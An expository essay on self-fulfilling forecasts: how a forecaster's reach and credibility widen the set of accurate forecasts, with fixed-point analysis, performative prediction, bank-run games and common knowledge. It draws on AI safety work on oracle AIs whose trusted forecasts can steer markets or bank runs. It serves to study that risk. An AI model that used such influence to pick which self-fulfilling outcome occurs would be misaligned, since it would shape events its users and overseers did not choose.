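# How a predictor's reach and credibility widen its range of self-fulfilling outcomes

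## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A public forecast can change the event it predicts. Depositors who read that their bank will fail take their money out, and drivers who hear that a road will be jammed choose another one. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about such forecasts since at least the 1920s, mostly over whether a forecaster who influences events can still be right. A less familiar question is how many different forecasts would be right. One proposed answer is that a forecaster whom few people hear or believe has essentially one accurate forecast available, and that this number may rise to several when many people consult and trust the forecaster.

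In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, whose stock market forecasts investors trust highly. If it forecasts a rise, investors buy and push prices up, and if it forecasts a fall, they sell and push prices down. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. Hudson and Treutlein also point to two real prediction markets, each on whether a particular person would find a research partner or a romantic one. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could influence people deciding whether to get in touch.

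When an analyst with a dozen readers forecasts a rise in share prices, the forecast comes true only if prices were going to rise anyway. As the law professor Saul Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the market rarely responds to one investment manager, but many people do react to a well-known forecaster with a good record, particularly one who invests money on the same view.

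### Response functions and self-consistent forecasts

If p is the announced forecast, the response function f(p) gives the probability (or size) of the event once people have heard the forecast. For example, the event might be "the share index closes higher tomorrow". If its chance is 55% whatever an unknown analyst publishes, then f(p) = 0.55 for every p. If a trusted oracle makes the forecast instead, f(0.9) might be 0.9 and f(0.1) might be 0.1.

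A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. The analyst has one self-consistent forecast, 0.55, and the oracle has at least two.

A forecast can be a good guess about what would happen without it and still turn out wrong once it is made. The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who gives one pound more than anyone predicts, up to a limit of £2 million. Every prediction below the limit is therefore a pound too low. The only self-consistent prediction is £2 million, even if the donor had planned to give far less before anyone made a prediction.

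A forecast is self-defeating when announcing it makes the predicted event less likely. Levmore's oldest example is the prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. In Levmore's everyday example, a teacher warns a student that they will fail an important test, so the student studies harder and passes. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the essay that gave the field its best-known term, describes a student who is also convinced of coming failure but worries instead of studying, and fails. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the students respond differently, and the wording of a forecast doesn't show how someone will respond to it.

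Even when most forecasts would defeat themselves, one can still be accurate. Suppose drivers choose between two equally good routes, and each avoids the route that the forecast describes as busy. If the forecaster announces that 80% will take route A, only 20% do. If the share who take route A after a forecast of p is f(p) = 1 − p, only a forecast of 50% comes true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who act against what they expect of others "hermits" and people who act in line with it "trackers". The drivers are hermits, while bank depositors who want to withdraw if others are withdrawing are trackers.

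### Why the sunrise does not count

"The sun will rise tomorrow" is a self-consistent forecast because it comes true whether or not people react to it. It would be odd to call it self-fulfilling, since the forecast doesn't cause the sunrise. Merton makes the same distinction using Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return.

Two papers add a counterfactual test for whether a prediction fulfilled itself. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, asks what would have happened if nobody had released the prediction. If the event would have occurred anyway, the prediction did not fulfil itself, even if its release would have been enough to bring the event about. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks instead what would have happened under a different belief. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted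 teaches in a way that makes the pupil do well, but if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, the pupil would have done poorly.

A forecast can change an outcome even when no other forecast would have been accurate. Suppose half of a town's residents would vote if nobody published a forecast. Forecasts of high turnout encourage people to vote, so a forecast of p produces turnout of 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is then accurate, and it raises turnout by ten percentage points. It is also the only accurate forecast. For example, a forecast of 80% would produce turnout of 70%, and one of 40% would produce 50%.

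In the strict sense, a self-consistent forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because somebody announced it, and a different forecast would also have come true if announced instead, so there must be at least two self-consistent forecasts. The oracle's forecast of rising prices meets this definition because a forecast of falling prices would also have come true. The turnout forecast does not, though many people would call it self-fulfilling in a looser sense.

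Neither forecast has to guarantee its outcome. Kopec imagines a presidential election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among the voters who have decided, with ten more voters who will each toss a coin. Left alone, Smith wins with a probability above 99.9%, since Jones needs all ten coins. An analyst then goes on television and predicts a victory for Jones, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Now Jones wins with a probability above 99.9%. Older philosophical definitions would have excluded this case, because a small chance remains that the broadcast changes nothing. Kopec's remedy was to define the effect by the change in probability, which is also how a response function treats it. (Had the analyst predicted a victory for Smith, and had that prediction attracted extra Smith voters or none at all, Smith would almost certainly have won. Two opposite broadcasts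 could each have been right.)

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causation and think their belief merely reflected the facts. By that standard, driving on the left in Britain is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since drivers know they keep left only because everyone else does. The condition suits a sociologist who studies collective error, but it is better left out when counting the forecasts that would hold. In an example of Levmore's, the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, and a factory owner has reason to postpone building even if they understand how such predictions fulfil themselves. The owner need only expect others to believe the Federal Reserve.

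### Reach, credibility and influence

Credibility here means how far people who learn of a forecast act as if it were true, whatever they privately believe. A factory owner who doubts a forecast of recession but cancels the factory anyway is treating the forecast as fully credible. Reach is the share who learn of the forecast among the people whose actions decide the outcome. If 3 of a firm's 300 equal shareholders read a newsletter, the newsletter's reach for that firm's share price is 1%, however many other subscribers it has.

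The simplest way to combine reach and credibility is to multiply them. This gives the influence weight, w, which is the share of the outcome that responds to the forecast. If 60% of a bank's depositors hear a prediction of its failure and half of those act on it, w is 0.3. This is a simplification, since a few large depositors may matter more than thousands of small ones, and the people who hear a forecast may be the ones most inclined to believe it. But it separates reach from credibility, which people often lump together as "influence". A tabloid horoscope reaches many people but probably has little credibility on investment decisions, while a family doctor reaches few people but has high credibility with them.

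Both quantities depend on the forecaster and the question. Even if the whole world follows and trusts an astronomer's prediction of a comet's path, w is still zero, because people's actions don't affect where the comet goes.

### From Morgenstern's doubt to the 1954 proofs

The early debate was over whether public forecasting could work at all. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces it to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

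Merton's 1948 essay described the opposite danger. In its central parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing, with a large part of its assets liquid. One Wednesday, three days before their payday, some two dozen factory workers queue at the tellers' windows. The bank's president knows that a rumour of insolvency, "once believed by enough depositors", would make the bank insolvent, and by the end of Thursday it has. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes behaviour which makes it true. Biggs prefers "false or arbitrary", because in some cases there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. For example, when police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but one can still say that it would have dispersed if the police had held off.

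Merton's phrase about "enough depositors" already contains reach and credibility in rough form. A rumour that two depositors believe leaves a solvent bank standing. (Why depositors run even when they doubt the rumour themselves is a matter for game theory.)

In 1954, Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern with a paper on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which modeled the price of a commodity. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology. For a single probability, the argument can be made with a plot of f(p), the probability of the event once the forecast p is announced, against p. The forecast is accurate wherever the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore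 meet the diagonal at least once, so at least one forecast is accurate when announced. Brouwer's theorem extends the argument to many quantities at once.

The proof requires the curve to be continuous. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank only if the published probability of failure is 50% or more, and a rescue cuts the true probability from 70% to 10%. Any published figure below 50% is then too low, and any figure of 50% or more is too high, so no accurate forecast exists. This can also happen in less contrived cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of general exchange under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

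Proving that an accurate public forecast exists also doesn't show how to find it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, as Palacio-Vera explains it, the price depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on how much they believe the public forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different response function and a different accurate forecast. A forecaster would have to know the whole system of equations, including the forecaster's own credibility, to work out what to announce.

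Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a method for forecasters who do not know the response function but can publish predictions and observe what follows. The method also works when the response function is discontinuous, because the forecaster may randomise. With the regulator above, a forecaster who announces 49% in two cases out of three and 50% in the third publishes an average of just over 49%, and on average half of the banks fail. The average forecast is about right, though each announcement is far off. Matching the average is the weakest test of accuracy, and Perdomo's theorem covers much stricter ones. But Perdomo also proves that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

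*Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates the 1954 result as showing that, in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists. One was enough to answer Morgenstern, but the theorem sets no upper limit on the number, and this matters for an influential forecaster. If outcomes are plotted against published forecasts, the curve must meet the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal, at least once. It may also meet the diagonal three times or run along it for a stretch, and every forecast at those points would come true if published.

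### The claim in three premises

The idea that a more influential forecaster has more accurate forecasts to choose from rests on three premises:

1. A forecaster's influence on an outcome grows with reach and credibility.
2. Greater influence adds self-consistent forecasts.
3. Where several forecasts are self-consistent, the forecaster's announcement settles which of them happens.

The premise about reach and credibility is nearly true by definition once w is their product, and Levmore's contrast between the ordinary manager and the famous investor fits it. The premise still has empirical content, because readers who act in line with a forecast may have already planned to do so. In that case, a large audience that appears to follow the forecast would make the forecaster seem more influential than they are.

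Greater reach and credibility may not add self-consistent forecasts. Whether they do depends largely on whether people are trackers, who move toward what is forecast, or hermits, who move away from it. When everyone is a tracker, Palacio-Vera's model has a continuum of possible outcomes, and any of them comes true if a forecaster announces it and the public fully believes it. If the outcome were instead only half the announced figure, a forecast that seven-eighths of people will cooperate would yield seven-sixteenths, and only a forecast of zero would come true. Credibility can therefore make a large difference among trackers. Among hermits, who avoid a road forecast to be busy, a stronger response makes the curve relating outcome to forecast fall more steeply. A continuous falling curve crosses the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, exactly once, so even a traffic forecaster trusted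 by every driver would have only one accurate forecast to give.

The last premise assumes that the forecaster can influence events as well as choose what to forecast. This seems obvious in the share-price example because there is only one oracle and everyone listens to it. It is not obvious when there are two trusted oracles and one forecasts a rise while the other forecasts a fall. Even a single oracle may fail to influence an investor who believes it but suspects that other investors do not.

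## How many accurate forecasts exist at each level of influence

To count the self-consistent forecasts at each level of influence, one needs the response function for each value of w. Let b be the outcome if nobody publishes a forecast, and let g(p) be the outcome if everyone hears the forecast p and acts as if it were true. For a forecaster with influence weight w, the response function is then

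f(p) = (1 − w)b + w·g(p).

Suppose half the households in a town would install solar panels if nobody made a forecast, so b = 0.5. Suppose also that 80% would install them if the whole town heard and trusted a forecast of 90%, so g(0.9) = 0.8. If a forecaster with w = 0.1 announces 90%, then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 53% of households install panels, and the forecast is wrong by 37 percentage points. With w = 1, the same forecast would be wrong by 10 points.

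If a forecaster has little influence, all of its accurate forecasts lie in a narrow range, whatever g is. Since g(p) lies between 0 and 1, every possible outcome lies between (1 − w)b and (1 − w)b + w, an interval of length w. An accurate forecast equals its outcome, so it lies in that interval too. With w = 0.05 and b = 0.5, every accurate forecast is between 47.5% and 52.5%.

That interval can still contain more than one accurate forecast. Suppose those who trust the forecaster all install panels if the forecast is 50% or more, and none do if it is lower. Any forecast below 50% then produces an outcome of 47.5%, and any other forecast produces 52.5%, so both 47.5% and 52.5% are accurate. It is therefore safer to say that an obscure forecaster's accurate forecasts lie close together than to say that there is almost exactly one.

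The model fits outcomes that are shares or averages, such as turnout or the proportion of drivers on a road. Applying it to yes-or-no events that depend on a total takes more care. In Kopec's election, 18 extra voters reversed the result, and they could have been a tiny fraction of the electorate. A forecaster who reaches 1% of voters can change the vote share by at most one percentage point but may change the probability of victory by much more. For such an event, w has to measure influence on the probability, which the size of the audience can badly understate.

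### When only one forecast can be accurate

If raising the forecast by one percentage point always raises the outcome by less than one point, at most one forecast can be accurate. For 30% and 40% to both be accurate, raising the forecast from 30% to 40% would have to raise the outcome by ten points, but the outcome would rise by less than that.

Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for every pair of forecasts p and q. If p and q are both accurate, then f(p) = p and f(q) = q, so |p − q| ≤ L|p − q|. This is possible only if p = q. The bound also rules out jumps in f, so its curve meets the diagonal at least once, and exactly one forecast is accurate.

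This is a simple case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also provides a way to find the accurate forecast. The forecaster announces any number, observes the outcome, announces that outcome as the next forecast, and repeats. Each round multiplies the distance to the accurate forecast by at most L.

In the model, the slope of f is w times the slope of g. If g has no jumps and its steepest slope is s, there is exactly one accurate forecast whenever w × s is below 1. More than one accurate forecast is therefore possible only when the predictor has enough influence and the response to its forecast is steep enough.

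*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The steepest slope of this curve is about 1.245. So if the curve described readers who had all heard the forecast and trusted it completely, a newspaper with an influence weight below 0.80 would have only one accurate forecast, however likely a run was without a forecast.

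Machine learning has a closely related condition for predictions that change the data or outcomes they are about, which researchers call performative predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version helped to shape. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the data's sensitivity to the model is less than γ/β. Sensitivity is how far the distribution of the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the loss function, the penalty for errors that training minimises, and β limits how fast the slope of that function can change. When the model is a single number and the penalty is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition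 becomes a sensitivity below 1, which is Banach's condition.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be relaxed in general. For any sensitivity of γ/β or more, they can construct a case in which retraining never settles. This does not prove that several stable models exist, since a strong response can also leave only one stable model or none.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that there can be more than one stable model, and that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces. A forecaster can likewise confirm that an announced forecast came true. But that doesn't show whether a different forecast would have too, because that depends on how people would have responded to the other forecast.

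Having only one stable model doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all the available models, once each is judged on the data it would itself produce. (How different self-consistent forecasts score is a question about a forecaster's incentives.)

### An audience that makes every forecast come true

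The simplest trusting audience does exactly what the forecast says, so that g(p) = p. These are Palacio-Vera's trackers. The error is then

f(p) − p = (1 − w)(b − p).

If w is below 1, the error is zero only when p = b. Even a forecaster with w = 0.99 has just one exactly accurate forecast, the same one as an unknown analyst. More influence doesn't increase the number of exactly accurate forecasts until w reaches 1, when every forecast is accurate.

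In practice, people accept forecasts that are slightly wrong. If a forecast counts as accurate when it is within ε of the outcome, the accurate forecasts are those within ε/(1 − w) of b. When ε is 2 percentage points, this margin is 2 points for a forecaster with no influence, 2.1 points at w = 0.05, 20 points at w = 0.9, and 40 points at w = 0.95. If b is 50%, a forecaster with w = 0.95 can therefore announce anything from 10% to 90% and be within 2 points of the outcome.

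This is one way to make "almost exactly one accurate forecast" precise. A forecaster with little influence can move away from b by only slightly more than the error people would tolerate anyway.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a more general version of this response, in which the average outcome is α times a stable signal plus β times the prediction. The model above is the case α = 1 − w and β = w. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The stable signal is the video's quality. Even if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, the predictions still end up tracking quality after repeated retraining.

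Retraining may take a long time to bring the forecast close to b, though. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from b by w. At w = 0.9, a forecast that starts 40 points too high is still about 14 points too high after ten rounds, and it takes 29 rounds to come within two points. Meanwhile, the forecaster sees only small errors, because even the first forecast misses its outcome by just four points, although it is 40 points away from what would have happened without it. At w = 0.05, one round brings the same forecast within two points of b.

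Hardt also shows how to estimate the influence w from two rounds of retraining. Suppose a forecaster announces 90%, observes 86%, announces 86%, and observes 82.4%. The outcome fell by 3.6 points when the forecast fell by 4, so w is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Since 0.86 = 0.1b + 0.9 × 0.9, the outcome without a forecast would have been b = 50%. The calculation assumes that b and w stay the same between rounds and that noise doesn't hide the changes.

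The w = 1 case also has a counterpart in language models. Hardt considers a model that developers retrain on a mixture of fresh text and the model's own output. If the mixture includes a fixed share of fresh text, however small, the model converges to the distribution of that text. If there is no fresh text and the model's output is unlimited, retraining doesn't change the model, so every starting point is stable.

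### An audience with a tipping point

People may instead respond weakly to a forecast near 0% or 100% and strongly to one in the middle. An S-shaped curve describes this:

g(p) = 1/(1 + exp(−8(p − ½))).

If everyone hears and trusts the forecast, announcing 40% leads to an outcome of 31%, announcing 50% leads to 50%, and announcing 60% leads to 69%. The slope is greatest at p = ½, where it equals 2, so there cannot be more than one accurate forecast while w is below ½. Responses can be this steep when people have to coordinate, because each person also reacts to what they expect the others to do.

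When b = ½, there is one self-consistent forecast, 50%, for every w up to and including ½. Above ½ there are three, at about 18%, 50% and 82% when w = 0.75, and about 2%, 50% and 98% when w = 1. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, an economic analysis of people who want to conform to others' behaviour, has a comparable threshold. Its choices follow generalised logistic models, and more than one self-consistent average choice exists once the social interactions are strong enough.

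The number of accurate forecasts also depends on b, the share of people who would act without a forecast. If b is only 20%, the extra accurate forecasts don't appear until w is about 0.79. At w = 0.8, the accurate forecasts are about 6%, 63% and 73%. When w is between 0.5 and 0.79, part of the curve has a slope above 1, but that part lies too low to reach the diagonal. A steep response is therefore necessary for extra forecasts when there are no jumps, but it isn't sufficient. People who ignore the forecaster keep the outcome low, so the forecaster needs enough influence to offset them.

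A forecaster can have considerable freedom to choose among nearly accurate forecasts just before the number of exactly accurate ones rises from one to three. With b = ½ and w = ½, 50% is still the only exactly accurate forecast, but the curve runs so close to the diagonal that any forecast from about 34% to 66% is within two points of its outcome. With the proportional audience at the same influence weight, only forecasts from 46% to 54% are that close.

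At w = 0.75, only two of the three accurate forecasts are stable under repeated forecasting. If the forecaster always announces the last outcome as the next forecast, the slope of f at an accurate forecast determines whether a small error grows or shrinks. The slope is about 0.39 at both 18% and 82%, so an error of one point shrinks to roughly 0.4 points in the next round. A forecast of exactly 50% stays accurate, but the slope there is 1.5, so a small error grows. If the forecaster announces 51%, the outcome is 51.5%, the next is 52.2%, and after ten rounds the forecast has reached 79%.

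The same is true of the middle forecast in the bank-run example. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable under small errors, but a newspaper that announces 55% instead of 60% gets an outcome of about 54% and starts to drift down towards 10%. A forecaster who makes a single announcement and knows the response function exactly can still choose 60%, but one who learns from past outcomes is unlikely to stay there.

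### When people act against the forecast

When drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be busy, a higher forecast leads to less traffic. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down a small country road that the road becomes congested.

Suppose 80% of drivers would take the main road without a forecast, and that when the forecast share is p, a share g(p) = 1 − p of the drivers who trust it take that road. The accurate forecast is then ((1 − w)0.8 + w)/(1 + w), which is 77% at w = 0.05, 60% at w = 0.5 and 50% at w = 1. Greater influence changes which forecast is accurate, but there is only one at each level of influence, as there is for any continuous response that falls as the forecast rises.

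The table compares the three audiences. The proportional column shows the forecasts within two points of their outcomes, and the other columns show those that match exactly.

| w | Proportional, b = 50% | S-shaped, b = 50% | S-shaped, b = 20% | Avoiding, b = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48–52% | 50% | 19% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 46–54% | 50% | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 42–58% | 18%, 50%, 82% | 7% | 54% |
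| 0.9 | 30–70% | 8%, 50%, 92% | 4%, 54%, 88% | 52% |
| 1 | 0–100% | 2%, 50%, 98% | 2%, 50%, 98% | 50% |

When the outcome falls continuously as the forecast rises, only one forecast is accurate, but a forecaster who uses each outcome as the next forecast may never reach it. In the traffic example with w = 1, a forecaster who starts at 80% alternates between 80% and 20% forever. With the S-shaped curve reversed, almost any starting forecast other than 50% leads to forecasts that swing between about 2% and 98%, each badly wrong.

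A response that drops suddenly, as with the regulator who rescues failing banks, may leave no accurate forecast at all. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Whether such a drop rules out every accurate forecast depends on the forecaster's influence, w. Suppose b = 0.3 and a fully trusting audience responds as in their example. Any forecast below ½ then produces an outcome of 0.3 + 0.7w, which is an accurate forecast as long as it is below ½. Once w reaches about 0.29, the outcome is no longer below ½ and no accurate forecast remains, so a more influential forecaster has fewer accurate forecasts here than an obscure one.

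Sudden drops can arise wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below some level (Farina and Perdomo, 2026, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*).

Even when people move towards the forecast, greater influence adds accurate forecasts to a smooth response only if w is large enough for the slope to exceed 1 somewhere and the steep part lies where the curve can cross the diagonal again. An upward jump in the right place can also add accurate forecasts, at a much lower w, as in the solar-panel example, but the accurate forecasts then lie close together.

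### Recent results on strong influence

When a forecast is a single probability and the response to it is known and continuous, plotting the response is enough to find an accurate forecast. Accurate forecasts of many connected quantities are much harder to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure ρ, which is the data's sensitivity multiplied by β/γ. When ρ is below 1, ordinary retraining converges to the single stable model. When ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is no known efficient method. How far above 1 ρ must be depends on how close an approximation one wants. The problem remains this hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly.

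Several self-consistent sets of forecasts may exist without the forecaster being able to compute one, which limits what it can gain from influence. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against adding a penalty to the training objective until retraining converges, since a strong penalty may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

Hardt is more optimistic about penalties, but has a different aim. In Hardt's model, the influence β can be greater than 1, in which case ordinary retraining generally diverges. A sufficiently strong penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge to predictions that are proportional to the stable signal but not necessarily accurate. If α = 1, β = 3 and the penalty is 6, for example, predictions settle at a quarter of the signal, but the outcomes they produce are 1.75 times the signal. Such predictions are adequate for ranking videos, where only the order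 matters, but would be poor for a forecaster who publishes probabilities.

Farina and Perdomo let the developer choose at random among several models, so no single model has to be stable. They prove that a broad class of learning algorithms produces a stable mixture, however the population responds. These are algorithms whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

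The guarantee holds only on average, as it does for Perdomo's earlier method, which also randomises. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at or below ½ and 0 when it is above. A stable mixture can then consist of forecasts close to 50%, even though each one is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

Forecasters can also be influential together when none is influential alone. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, analyse many predictors that retrain at the same time. They record how strongly each predictor can shift every other predictor's best model, and combine these effects into one number, the spectral radius, which measures how much a disturbance can grow as it passes around the network. If the spectral radius is below 1, there is only one equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

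Suppose ten price forecasters retrain on the same market, and a one-point change in any one of their forecasts shifts the best forecast for all ten, including its own, by 0.12 points. Each forecaster's influence alone is far below the threshold. But if all ten are too high by one point, the next round of forecasts is too high by 1.2 points, and the error keeps growing. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above the threshold in which every predictor that uses only local information steadily accumulates losses over a long period, but they don't show that several equilibria must exist there. Their result does imply that measuring only one forecaster's reach can understate the feedback in a market where many models retrain on each other's effects.

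### Many questions at once

Forecasters usually answer more than one question, which multiplies the number of accurate combinations of forecasts. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run at each of 20 unconnected banks, and both 10% and 90% would be accurate for each. Then all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of these forecasts would be accurate. Including the unstable 60% forecast for each bank raises the number to about 3.5 billion.

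This calculation requires the banks to be independent. If they had lent each other so much that either all or none would suffer runs, there might be only two accurate sets of answers. A long list of questions therefore gives a forecaster many more options only if the answers can vary separately.

The number of accurate forecasts is also a poor measure of how much they differ. Suppose a forecaster with w = 0.05 answers 20 independent questions in whole percentages, each with b = 50% and a proportional audience. If an error of up to two points is acceptable, the forecaster can give any answer from 48% to 52%. That allows five choices per question and about 95 trillion acceptable sets of answers, but every answer is within two points of b. By contrast, an influential forecaster with a single question and only two accurate answers, 2% and 98%, can almost decide the event.

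About two of the 20 banks will suffer runs if the newspaper announces 10% for every bank, and about 18 will if it announces 90%. A newspaper with an influence weight of 0.05 on each bank's probability of a run could change the expected number of runs by at most one, however many accurate sets of forecasts it had.

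## Why it matters whether others believe the forecast

A response function describes how an audience as a whole reacts to a forecast. In a bank run, though, each depositor's reaction depends on what they expect the others to do. A depositor who trusts the forecaster may still leave their money in the bank if they suspect that few others have heard the forecast.

### A bank with 100 depositors

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors and fails if more than 60 of them withdraw. A depositor who withdraws today gets 1, while one who stays gets 1.2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. A forecaster announces either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive", and depositors who don't hear the forecast stay.

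Without a forecast, the bank has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own action. One is that everyone stays, since a depositor who withdrew would get 1 instead of 1.2. The other is that everyone withdraws, since a depositor who stayed couldn't save the bank alone and would get nothing.

If the forecast reaches only 30 of the bank's 100 depositors, "the bank will fail" cannot come true, because the other 70 would keep the bank open even if all 30 withdrew. Readers who know this leave their money in, so the only accurate forecast is that the bank will survive.

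If the forecast reaches 80 people, and each knows that the other 79 have seen it, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" can be accurate. A reader who sees the forecast of failure and expects the others to withdraw can get 1 by withdrawing or nothing by staying. If the forecast is survival and the reader expects the others to stay, staying gives 1.2 and withdrawing gives 1.

Now suppose the forecaster sends the same 80 people private letters, and each thinks that only a few others received one. A few withdrawals can't make the bank fail, so each reader leaves their money in, and the bank survives. The only accurate forecast is "the bank will survive", even though the forecast has as many readers as before and they trust the forecaster just as much.

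Even when readers know how many others there are, "the bank will fail" needs an audience of at least 62 to be accurate. If all the readers in an audience of 61 withdrew, the bank would fail, but any reader who expected the other 60 to withdraw could save it by staying, and would earn 1.2 for doing so. Increasing the audience from 30 to 61 therefore adds no accurate forecast, while increasing it to 62 adds one.

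The example with the letters assumes that readers think about what would make the bank fail. Eighty people who took every forecast at face value would withdraw, and the bank would fail. Readers who think it through won't act on the letter, however honest and well informed they consider the forecaster. Credibility is defined here as readers acting on a forecast, so the letter's credibility with them is zero. The influence weight w in a coordination game therefore depends on what readers believe about each other as well as on readership and reputation.

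The cutoff of 60 is invented, but a similar cutoff arises in ordinary banking. In an example from Douglas Diamond's Nobel lecture, printed in The Nobel Prizes (2025), 100 people deposit 1 each, and the bank invests the money in a safe asset. The asset returns 2 per unit after two periods, but only 1 if the bank sells it after one. Depositors can take 1.28 after one period or 1.81 after two, and 25 of them will need their money early. To pay those 25, the bank sells 32 units. The remaining 68 grow to 136, enough to pay the other 75 depositors 1.81 each. If everyone withdrew early, the bank would have to sell 128 units, but it has only 100.

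With these numbers, waiting pays less than 1.28 once more than 56 people withdraw early. A depositor who expects 60 early withdrawals should therefore withdraw early too, even if they know the bank's assets are safe. Diamond describes both the run and the orderly outcome as self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Common knowledge

In the game with 100 depositors, a depositor may join a run without being sure it will happen. If a depositor thinks the bank will fail with probability q, staying earns 1.2 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the 1 from withdrawing when q is above 1/6. If everyone reads and accepts a forecast of a 20% chance of failure, everyone withdraws and the bank fails. If the forecast is 10%, everyone stays and the bank survives. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% are accurate, apart from an unstable case in which depositors are indifferent and choose at random.

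When two equally prominent forecasters disagree, the same threshold determines which one turns out to be right. A depositor who thinks the others are equally likely to follow either one puts the chance of failure at 50%, which is above the threshold, so depositors withdraw and the pessimist is right. If staying in a surviving bank paid 3 instead of 1.2, the threshold would be 2/3, so depositors would stay and the optimist would be right. The outcome here depends on the cost of being wrong, even if depositors trust both forecasters equally.

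All 80 readers may stay even if each knows that the other 79 have read the forecast. Suppose each thinks the others believe that almost no one else has read it. Each then expects the others to stay, and so stays too. A similar doubt could arise one level higher, about what the others think their fellow readers believe.

Common knowledge removes such doubts at every level. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defines an event as common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No real audience works through an endless chain, but a televised announcement comes close to common knowledge because each viewer can see that it is public. Depositors with a threshold of 1/6 also don't need to be certain that others will run. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecast was televised and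 that viewers will run has reason enough to withdraw, because 20% exceeds the threshold.

Diamond draws a similar conclusion about real bank runs. When nobody expects a run, starting one takes something that most depositors see and believe others see. A newspaper story that the bank is doing badly could start a run even if it is wrong. Depositors who know it is wrong may still withdraw because they think many others will act on it.

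People can also learn about a forecast from its effects. In Merton's parable a rumour of insolvency brings down the bank, but a depositor who hadn't heard it could have seen people queuing at the tellers' windows. If depositors who missed the forecast could watch its readers withdraw, an audience of 30 might be enough to cause a run after all. The assumption that people who miss the forecast leave their money in the bank is therefore important, and it is probably least realistic where withdrawals are easy to see.

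### Several equilibria but one accurate forecast

The bank has two equilibria whether or not anyone makes a forecast, but not every forecaster can choose between two accurate forecasts. Suppose depositors will run if a queue forms outside the bank on Wednesday and will leave their money in otherwise. A newsletter that nobody reads has no effect on the queue, so if the chance of a queue is 5%, the newsletter's only accurate forecast is a 5% chance of failure. A forecaster whom all the depositors follow, and know each other to follow, can bring about either equilibrium by forecasting it.

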